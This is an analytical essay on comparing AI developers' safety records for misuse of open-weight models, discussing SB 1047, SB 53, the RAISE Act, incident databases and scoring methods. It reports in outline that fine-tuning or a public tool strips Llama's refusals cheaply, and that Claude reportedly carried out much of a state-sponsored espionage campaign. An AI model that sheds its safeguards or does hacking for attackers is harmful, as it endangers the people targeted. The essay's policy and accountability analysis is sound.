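California came close to writing the release rule into law with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Meta had reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so even that model would have been exempt.

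A developer of a covered model would have had to take reasonable care to stop both the model and its derivatives from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. It would also have had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". This would have pushed developers to test their models against hostile fine-tuning. The duty to be able to shut a model down covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, so developers could have met it.

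Other clauses dealt with arguments that come up about Llama.

- The bill did not count harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, which is a rough version of marginal risk.
- In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety plan with those of developers of similarly powerful models.
- A contract could not shift liability for a violation to someone in exchange for using the model. The compensation clause in Llama's licence would have been no protection for a covered model.

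Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have counted as a developer only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the $10 million floor as permanent protection for the open-source community, since people who spend less have no obligations. Someone who spent $200 on fine-tuning would have been exempt, as under the EU guidelines, but SB 1047 explicitly kept the original developer responsible for derivatives.

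The bill had a gap, probably a drafting slip. It counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this would have left out a copy whose refusals someone had removed with $200 of fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning is the most cited way to make Llama uncensored, and the bill was intended to cover it. A copy with directly edited weights might still have counted, because the bill separately covered modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning".

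### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal view

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's guide *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. In effect, it gives the promise rule legal force and also requires developers to make some promises.

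Fine-tuning now matters mainly for deciding which models the law covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a model's computing total includes both its original training and later modifications, and that the threshold is still 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, this might mean that someone who briefly fine-tunes a model already over the threshold has also trained a frontier model. That would matter little for most derivatives, because the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

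New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the governor signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The definition, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, counts modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The original version also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendments dropped this. Neither definition repeats SB 1047's express duty of care over other people's derivatives. A developer's published framework may still address them, as Meta's does in its sentence about enhanced capabilities, and SB 53 gives that sentence more weight than it had as a voluntary statement.

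In July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1, NTIA advised the federal government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence about their risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. Meta's defenders can fairly cite this advice to show that releasing open weights was not reckless in itself. It doesn't show that Meta prepared any particular release carefully, because NTIA was advising on whether the government should restrict a whole category of models, and a company can be careless in doing something the government is right to allow.

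### Partnership on AI's division of roles

The most detailed division of work comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit industry body that Facebook helped to found. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), later expanded to cover open models, names a primary actor for each safeguard and often a secondary one who should support it.

| Role | Main tasks in the guidance |
|---|---|
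| Model provider, such as Meta | Filter training data, test for misuse, release in stages, develop safeguards that are hard to remove |
| Model adapter | Preserve or add to the provider's safeguards, and fit them to the purpose |
| Hosting service | Handle reports, moderate the models it lists, make harmful ones harder to find, enforce its terms |
| Application developer | Filter output, monitor use, respond to incidents |

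The guidance supports the release rule. It makes the provider first responsible for testing for misuse, and mentions fine-tuning a model to bring out its worst behaviour as one method. It also acknowledges that after an open release the original developer will "in effect be unable to decommission" systems that other people build, so the provider's main chance to prevent harm comes before release.

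Partnership on AI's guidance, like Meta's developer guide, mostly describes people who intend to cooperate. When someone adapting a model doesn't, the hosting service is the next party with any control, so the guidance is useful for cases like Dolphin, which people downloaded from well-known sites. If a site keeps listing a model built for fraud after people report it, the site has failed at its own task, regardless of what Meta did.

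The guidance uses "can" and "could" for many of these tasks, so ignoring one of them is not automatically a shortfall. A record-keeper can use it to identify whose task each safeguard was. For example, it makes filtering a propaganda site's output the job of the application developer rather than of Meta, the model provider.

### Where a safety record should differ from the law

When Alder, the gang and a hosting site have all contributed to a pensioner's loss, a court must decide how much each pays, and it may reasonably assign more to a party that can afford it. Strict liability goes further and makes a company pay even if it took all reasonable care, because the company can spread the cost among its customers. Neither approach shows how careful a developer was. A judgment against Meta under strict liability should therefore go into the record as a fact, and count as a shortfall only if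 the evidence in the case showed carelessness.

A court also needs someone with a loss the law recognises. If Alder promises a biological weapons test and skips it, and nobody is hurt, there may be nobody who can sue. A safety record should still include the skipped test, because people consult the record to judge how the developer will behave next time. A company can also owe a fine for late paperwork that affected nobody's safety, but a record-keeper should not give this the same weight as a skipped test.

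Legislators choose thresholds such as a third of the training compute, 10²⁶ operations or $10 million partly because companies can check them in advance. The thresholds also spare thousands of harmless hobbyists from paperwork meant for large companies, which is a good reason to have them. But the compute or money spent on a modification is a poor measure of its danger, and someone keeping a safety record doesn't need to spare anyone paperwork. The record-keeper can hold the person who spent $200 on an uncensored model fully responsible for advertising it to fraudsters, even if no regulator would call that person a provider.

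A court applies the law in force at the time, and most of these laws came after Llama. Someone compiling a safety record can still find that a company fell short where no law applied, if the danger was publicly known and a precaution was available.

Courts, unlike record-keepers, can make a company hand over its documents. If a lawsuit showed that Meta had privately run a hostile fine-tuning test on Llama 3, the record-keeper would have to reopen the entry. A careful test with reassuring results would remove most of the shortfall, while an alarming result that Meta had set aside would make it much worse.

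## Entering derivative misuse in a comparison of developers

A form with eight fields records the basis for each entry, which a record-keeper may need to see if the entry is reopened. Using the same form for every company makes it harder to judge one more strictly than another. The form has no field for the verdict, because two people can agree on all eight answers and still apply different rules to them.

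### The form, filled in for two cases

CopyCop is a harm that probably involved a Llama derivative, whereas the Financial Times and Alice stripped Llama 3.3 only as a test.

| Field | CopyCop | Llama 3.3 stripped by journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | A Russian-funded network deceived readers with about 300 fake news sites | Testers removed the model's refusals and got answers that the original had declined to give. A test, not a harm |
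| Evidence grade | Operation: technical traces. Use of a Llama model: close to admitted. Release: inferred. Modifier: unknown | Admitted, since the newspaper did it and named the model |
| Model and release date | Probably Llama 3 8B, 18 April 2024 | Llama 3.3, December 2024 |
| Promise concerned | No breach found. The ban on disinformation binds users, not Meta | No breach found. Meta's first safety framework came two months after the release |
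| What was foreseeable | Meta expected wider access to bring more abuse, and outsiders had stripped Llama 2 for under $200 | A researcher had stripped the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in thirty minutes, five months before the release |
| Safeguard left unused | A hostile fine-tuning test, which would not have stopped the rewriting of news. Withholding the base model, if the network used Dolphin | A hostile fine-tuning test. No known method would have reliably kept the refusals in place |
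| What the release added | Independence from AI providers, which a Mixtral derivative could also have given | Not measured. The testers did not compare the model with its rivals |
| Developer's response | Not researched | Meta declined to comment. Alice had not warned it beforehand |

"Not researched" means that someone still has to check what Meta did, not that Meta did nothing. In its report on CopyCop, Recorded Future advises AI providers to track how foreign influence operations use their products. Meta could not track use on a server in Moscow, but it could see that Hugging Face and Ollama were offering Dolphin and Lexi to anyone. The last field for CopyCop should record whether Meta ever raised those models with either site.

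The incident field can also record severity. Recorded Future reports that CopyCop's stories routinely reach categories three and four on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads. Like the audience figures, that rating covers the whole network, including its videos.

The journalists' test needs a different kind of entry because it is an "issue" under the AI Incident Database's rules for editors. Those rules reserve "incident" for events and use "issue" for a hazard or concern without a qualifying event.

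The test also needs a second form, for Google, because The Irish Times reported that a version of Gemma 3 complied with harmful requests too. The last field on Google's form would differ from Meta's. Google told the newspaper that its open models "undergo rigorous internal safety evaluations prior to launch". Filling in only Meta's form would present a finding about open models as a finding about Meta. GitHub, which hosts the tool the journalists used, said that it bans content directly supporting attacks but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value. GitHub's response belongs in a note, since hosting the tool was GitHub's decision.

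### How incident databases name the parties

Most record-keepers will find their cases in a public database, and the AI Incident Database is the obvious place to start. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reported that it held more than 1,200 incidents and near misses, 279 of them added since the beginning of 2025. The database's editors warn in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that a collection of incidents is only as useful for preventing new ones as its metadata, the labels people attach to each case.

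A comparison of developers depends on how incident databases label each party's role. The AI Incident Database's *Entity exploration and curation* describes a developer as responsible for creating an AI system, a deployer as using it, and an alleged victim as affected by its use. None of these roles fits someone who alters a finished model. The OECD's entry on CopyCop has labels for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the system's task, but none for developer or deployer.

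| Entry | Developer | Deployer | Does it name Meta? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, CopyCop (2025) | No label | No label | Yes, in the summary |
| AI Incident Database 701, Dougan's fake news sites | OpenAI, and unnamed makers of deepfake and synthetic media tools | Dougan, and unnamed propagandists | No |
| AI Incident Database 939, Chinese surveillance tool | Meta, OpenAI, Chinese state security researchers and others | Chinese state-linked actors and the Communist Party | Yes, as a developer |
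| AI Incident Database 578, the chatbot Allie | Meta | Individuals using LLaMA | Yes, as the developer |

CopyCop therefore counts against different companies in different sources. The OECD names Meta's model but not OpenAI, while the AI Incident Database's *John Mark Dougan* page lists OpenAI, but not Meta, as a developer in incident 701. Both can be right, because incident 701 dates from May 2024, before the network's own server started up that summer. Someone who counts one case for each operator, model and period would enter CopyCop twice, once under OpenAI and once under Meta.

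The choice of database can also leave the case out of the comparison. If a record-keeper took Meta's cases from the AI Incident Database and OpenAI's from the OECD's log, neither company would have CopyCop on its record. The OECD has an earlier entry on Dougan's sites, *AI-Driven Pro-Russian Disinformation Targets US Elections* (2024), but its summary refers only to "AI tools". So a search of the OECD's log for Dougan finds two entries for the same operation, and a search for OpenAI may find neither.

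The OECD marks the text of both entries as AI-generated. The later one attributes fake news to the models based on Llama 3 and also mistakenly attributes deepfakes to them, although they produce only text.

The lack of a role for modifiers has a bigger effect than any single mistake. The AI Incident Database's *Individual developers or creators using Meta's LLaMA model* lists the people who built the chatbot Allie as deployers and Meta as the developer. Anyone who counts incidents by developer will therefore attribute the chatbot to Meta, applying the downstream rule without having chosen it. A separate label for modifiers would let readers count either way.

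The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* already counts incidents by developer. Among incidents since 2015 whose developer is one of the ten most often reported, OpenAI accounts for 14% and Meta for 10%. The count begins eight years before the first LLaMA, so Meta's share can include incidents involving the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram. The initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the project takes its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by risk and severity. The project also found that the developer is unknown in almost half of all reported incidents. Incidents involving a model run on somebody's own computer probably fall into that group more often than those involving a well-known chatbot.

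Searching by model name is no better. The AI Incident Database's *LLaMA* page lists four incidents, and only one, the surveillance tool, is the kind of Llama misuse that critics have in mind. Another concerns software package names that several companies' models made up, and a third concerns pirated books in Meta's training data. The page omits Allie, although Meta is the only developer named in that case.

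In the last of the four cases, researchers found that badly configured servers running llama.cpp had exposed their users' prompts, some of which described the sexual abuse of fictional children. Despite its name, llama.cpp runs models from many companies, and the AI Incident Database's summary does not identify the ones involved. The database's *Users of llama.cpp servers* page lists Meta as a developer in the case, but its LLaMA page does not. A record-keeper should leave the case out of Meta's entries until somebody identifies the models.

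### The five rules applied to five companies

The next table applies each rule to these cases. It separates OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss from the models OpenAI keeps on its own servers, and includes Anthropic as a developer with no open weights. The verdicts illustrate how the rules work. They are based on a handful of cases and are not meant to be quoted as a ranking.

| Developer | Modifier rule | Downstream rule | Promise rule | Release rule | Added-harm rule |
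|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama) | Clean | CopyCop from mid-2024 counts in full | No breach found | Shortfall from Llama 3 onwards | A small share of CopyCop |
| Google (Gemma) | Clean | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Clean | Not researched | Not researched | No shortfall in testing | Not researched |
| OpenAI (hosted models) | Does not apply | CopyCop before mid-2024 counts in full | Not researched | Banned the surveillance tool's makers. Handling of CopyCop not researched | Perhaps a larger share of CopyCop than Meta's |
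| Alibaba (Qwen) | Clean | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Anthropic (hosted models) | Does not apply | A Chinese espionage campaign counts in full | Not researched | Detected and blocked the campaign. Earlier precautions not researched | Not researched |

Meta's record is clean under the modifier rule and the promise rule, and worst under the downstream rule. Under the release rule, Meta has a fault of its own, which would remain even if CopyCop turned out to have used a Mistral model. Under the added-harm rule, Meta is responsible for a small share of CopyCop's harm, but nobody can calculate that share.

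The modifier rule automatically clears every open-weight developer, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. It also does not apply when nobody altered the weights, as may be true of the surveillance tool built on Llama. The release rule needs a small extension for hosted models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep control of their models while people use them, so it is fair to judge them on how they used that control as well as on what they tested beforehand.

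DC Weekly's output more than doubled after it began using what was apparently OpenAI's model, and its later move to a self-hosted model brought no visible improvement. If that one site is representative, OpenAI's model added more to the network's output than Llama did, which would favor Meta in the added-harm column.

Fourteen of the thirty cells are empty. Filling them would require searching each company's commitments, its published testing and the known misuse of its models. The promise column has an answer only for Meta, so it cannot support any comparison yet. Alibaba has one filled cell, which the rule filled without any evidence. Printing the empty cells as zeros would make Alibaba look like one of the safest developers.

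The release rule compares Meta's shortfall with OpenAI's careful test of gpt-oss, but Meta released Llama 3 sixteen months before that test. The fair comparison for Llama 3 is with the models that Google and Alibaba were releasing in early 2024, so the empty cells for those models matter more than others. If either company had run a hostile fine-tuning test by then, Meta would look noticeably worse than a competitor facing the same evidence. Otherwise, Meta's shortfall would still be real, but it would be common to the industry and would do little to distinguish Meta from its rivals. The fair comparison for gpt-oss is with Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open.

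### Dividing by downloads or by releases

People will misuse a popular model more often than an obscure one, so a comparison of developers should adjust for scale. Suppose one developer, Alder, has published four models with a total of 400 million downloads and eight established cases of misuse. Another, Birch, has published twenty models with a total of 100 million downloads and four established cases. Birch has twice as many cases as Alder per download (four per 100 million against two) but a tenth as many per release (0.2 against two).

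Dividing by downloads comes closer to measuring how often use of a model leads to harm, which is what most people want to know, but total downloads are hard to count. If the count of cases includes misuse of derivatives, the denominator should include downloads of derivatives, which are spread over many accounts. Ollama's figure of 942,600 for Dolphin covers only one of them. Hosted models have no downloads, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to supply numbers of users or requests that outsiders could not check.

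Releases are easier to count, but developers can also manipulate the count more easily. Llama 3 came out in two sizes, each as a base model and an instruct model, which could count as one release or four. A developer could halve its rate of misuse per release by publishing every model in twice as many versions.

With so few established cases, it is better not to calculate a rate per download or per release. If CopyCop is the only case against Llama 3, one further discovery would double Meta's rate. A record-keeper can instead list the cases alongside the numbers of downloads and releases.

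It makes sense to divide shortfalls by the number of releases, because each release is a separate decision at which the developer could have taken more care. Meta's published accounts of the six releases from Llama 2 to Llama 4 describe no hostile fine-tuning test. Excluding Llama 2, for which the case against Meta is weak, leaves five releases with no such test described. Anyone can work out the same figure for Gemma or Qwen from public documents, however popular the models are.

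### Misuse that only some developers can see

Suppose criminals misuse Alder's open-weight model and the hosted model of another company, Cedar, a thousand times each. Cedar reviews its accounts, catches 60 cases and publishes 40. Outsiders trace three cases to Alder. A database would then show 40 cases for Cedar and three for Alder, although criminals misused both models equally often. If Cedar had not reviewed its accounts, it would have a better record than Alder.

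The Chinese surveillance tool is an example. It is on Meta's record because its makers debugged the code with ChatGPT and OpenAI's monitoring caught it. If they had used a model on their own computers instead, the tool might not be on either company's record. Nobody knows how many similar tools run on Llama, Gemma or Qwen without any contact with a hosted service.

Anthropic's largest entry, incident 1263 in the AI Incident Database, comes from the company's own disclosure. It describes an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored. Claude reportedly did much of the hacking on its own, against roughly 30 targets. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, blocked it, and published its findings on 13 November. The campaign is a serious harm and belongs in the record, but ranking Anthropic last because of it would discourage other companies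 from disclosing misuse.

Closed developers can also act on the misuse they detect. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* describes criminal tools built on Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok. Simonovich, the security researcher it interviewed, said that criminals can host Mixtral themselves, whereas xAI runs Grok and could in theory recognise the tools' instructions and cut off access. He expected this to become a "cat-and-mouse game", so the closed developer's advantage is limited.

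Tests are biased in the opposite direction, because the removal method the Financial Times used is hard to apply without the weights. A comparison therefore shows more embarrassing test results for open-weight developers and more incidents for closed ones.

A record-keeper can reduce both effects by comparing what each company did with what it could know. For a hosted model, that means checking whether the company looked for misuse, how quickly it acted, and whether it published what it found. For an open-weight model, it means checking what the company tested before release, whether it then monitored the public sites where derivatives appear, and whether it answered the reports it received. A company that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds should get credit, even though publishing adds to its list of harms.

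Critics of Meta may object that this is too lenient toward open-weight developers, because Meta chose to give up its ability to see how people use Llama. That choice should count against Meta, and under the release rule it does, because losing control of a model is a reason to expect more care before release. Also counting every case of misuse that Meta could not see afterwards would penalize the same decision twice.

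### Developers that promised little

Under the promise rule, Birch, which promised nothing, had a cleaner record than Alder, which kept seven of its eight promises. Scoring by the percentage of promises kept doesn't solve this, because no percentage can be calculated for Birch.

A better method is to list the subjects before looking at any company. They could include testing for misuse before release, testing altered versions, acting on reports of violations, and publishing incidents. Each company then gets one of four answers for each subject: promise kept, promise broken, no promise made, or not researched. Birch would get "no promise made" for every subject, so readers could see that its clean record means very little.

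Meta promised in 2025 to assess how people might enhance its most advanced models, which is a loose promise about altered versions. It made no promise to act on reports that somebody had broken the Llama licence. Its refusal to sign the EU's code of practice belongs on the list as "no promise made" for each subject that the code covers and Meta's own documents do not. Anyone making the comparison would need to search for promises by Alibaba and the other companies in the same way before saying whether Meta had promised more or less than they had.

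"No promise made" should not count as a breach. Promises are voluntary, and a company may have good reasons not to make a particular one. But the lack of a promise doesn't excuse the conduct. If Alder and Birch both skip a test that any careful developer would run, both have a shortfall, and Alder also has a breach. Alder's entry is then worse than Birch's on that subject, which is fair, because people may have relied on its promise. Over the whole list, Alder should still come out well ahead, because it ran the other seven tests.

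### Separate columns for misuse and broken promises

A comparison of developers should put misuse by other people, broken promises and shortfalls in separate columns, because the evidence for each is different. A broken promise can be established by reading two documents, while a harm may depend on a leaked passage in a single article. Adding the columns together gives a number with no clear meaning, because there is no agreed way to weigh fake news sites against a skipped test.

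Separate columns also let readers apply their own rule. Readers who accept the downstream rule can count the column of harms, while those who care only whether Meta keeps its commitments can ignore it. Published scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* and SaferAI's ratings combine several subjects into an overall grade, which is convenient, but readers who disagree with the weights have to separate the subjects again before they can apply their own.

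The main objection is that most readers want a single answer and will add up the columns themselves, probably by counting entries. A record-keeper who needs a total can address this by publishing how much each column counts before filling in any company's row. Misuse should then count for nothing on its own, but it can make a shortfall more serious if the neglected precaution would have made that misuse less likely. CopyCop would not add to Meta's shortfall over Llama 3, because a hostile fine-tuning test would not have prevented it. The shortfall would be considerably more serious if a Llama model stripped of its safeguards had helped with a dangerous task and such a test would have revealed that ability.

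Tests by outsiders belong in none of the three columns, but a record-keeper can attach them to the developer's next release.

### Errors that make a comparison unfair

Most unfair comparisons treat one company's evidence differently from another's without making any false statements, and the difference in treatment is usually visible.

| Error | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using a different source for each company | One operation appears under different companies, or under none | CopyCop in the OECD's log and the AI Incident Database |
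| Stretching one test to cover every company | The same striking figure appears in every row | Akerman's statement about the tool the journalists used |
| Treating missing evidence as good evidence | The companies that nobody has investigated come out best | Alibaba's row, with its empty cells read as clean |
| Matching by name | The source never identifies the model | The servers running llama.cpp |
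| Mixing release dates | A later model, or later research, sets the standard for an earlier one | Llama 3 against gpt-oss |
| Comparing a finished product with bare weights | Only one of the scores includes filters | Meta AI's refusal rate against that of a downloaded Kimi model |
| Treating disclosure as guilt | The company's own report is the only source for the case | Anthropic's espionage case |
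| Changing the rule between rows | The text blames users in one row and the release in another | Misuse of Qwen put down to criminals, and misuse of Llama to Meta |

When a true report about one model is stretched to cover others, the error is easy to miss. Akerman wrote that the tool can strip the safeguards from models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and others in under ten minutes on a standard laptop, but the Financial Times gave that time only for Llama 3.3. The tool's creator claimed 90 minutes for Gemma 4, but that was counted from the model's release, so it doesn't show how long the work took. The ten-minute figure should therefore appear only in Meta's row, and the other developers' models need to be measured separately.

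Changing the rule between rows is hard to notice in one's own work. One way to catch it is to remove the company and model names from the completed forms and ask a second person to judge each one by the stated rule. The release dates have to stay because the standard of care depends on them, though a well-informed reader may guess some of the companies from the dates. If the verdicts change when the names are restored, the record-keeper has been judging the companies by their reputations.
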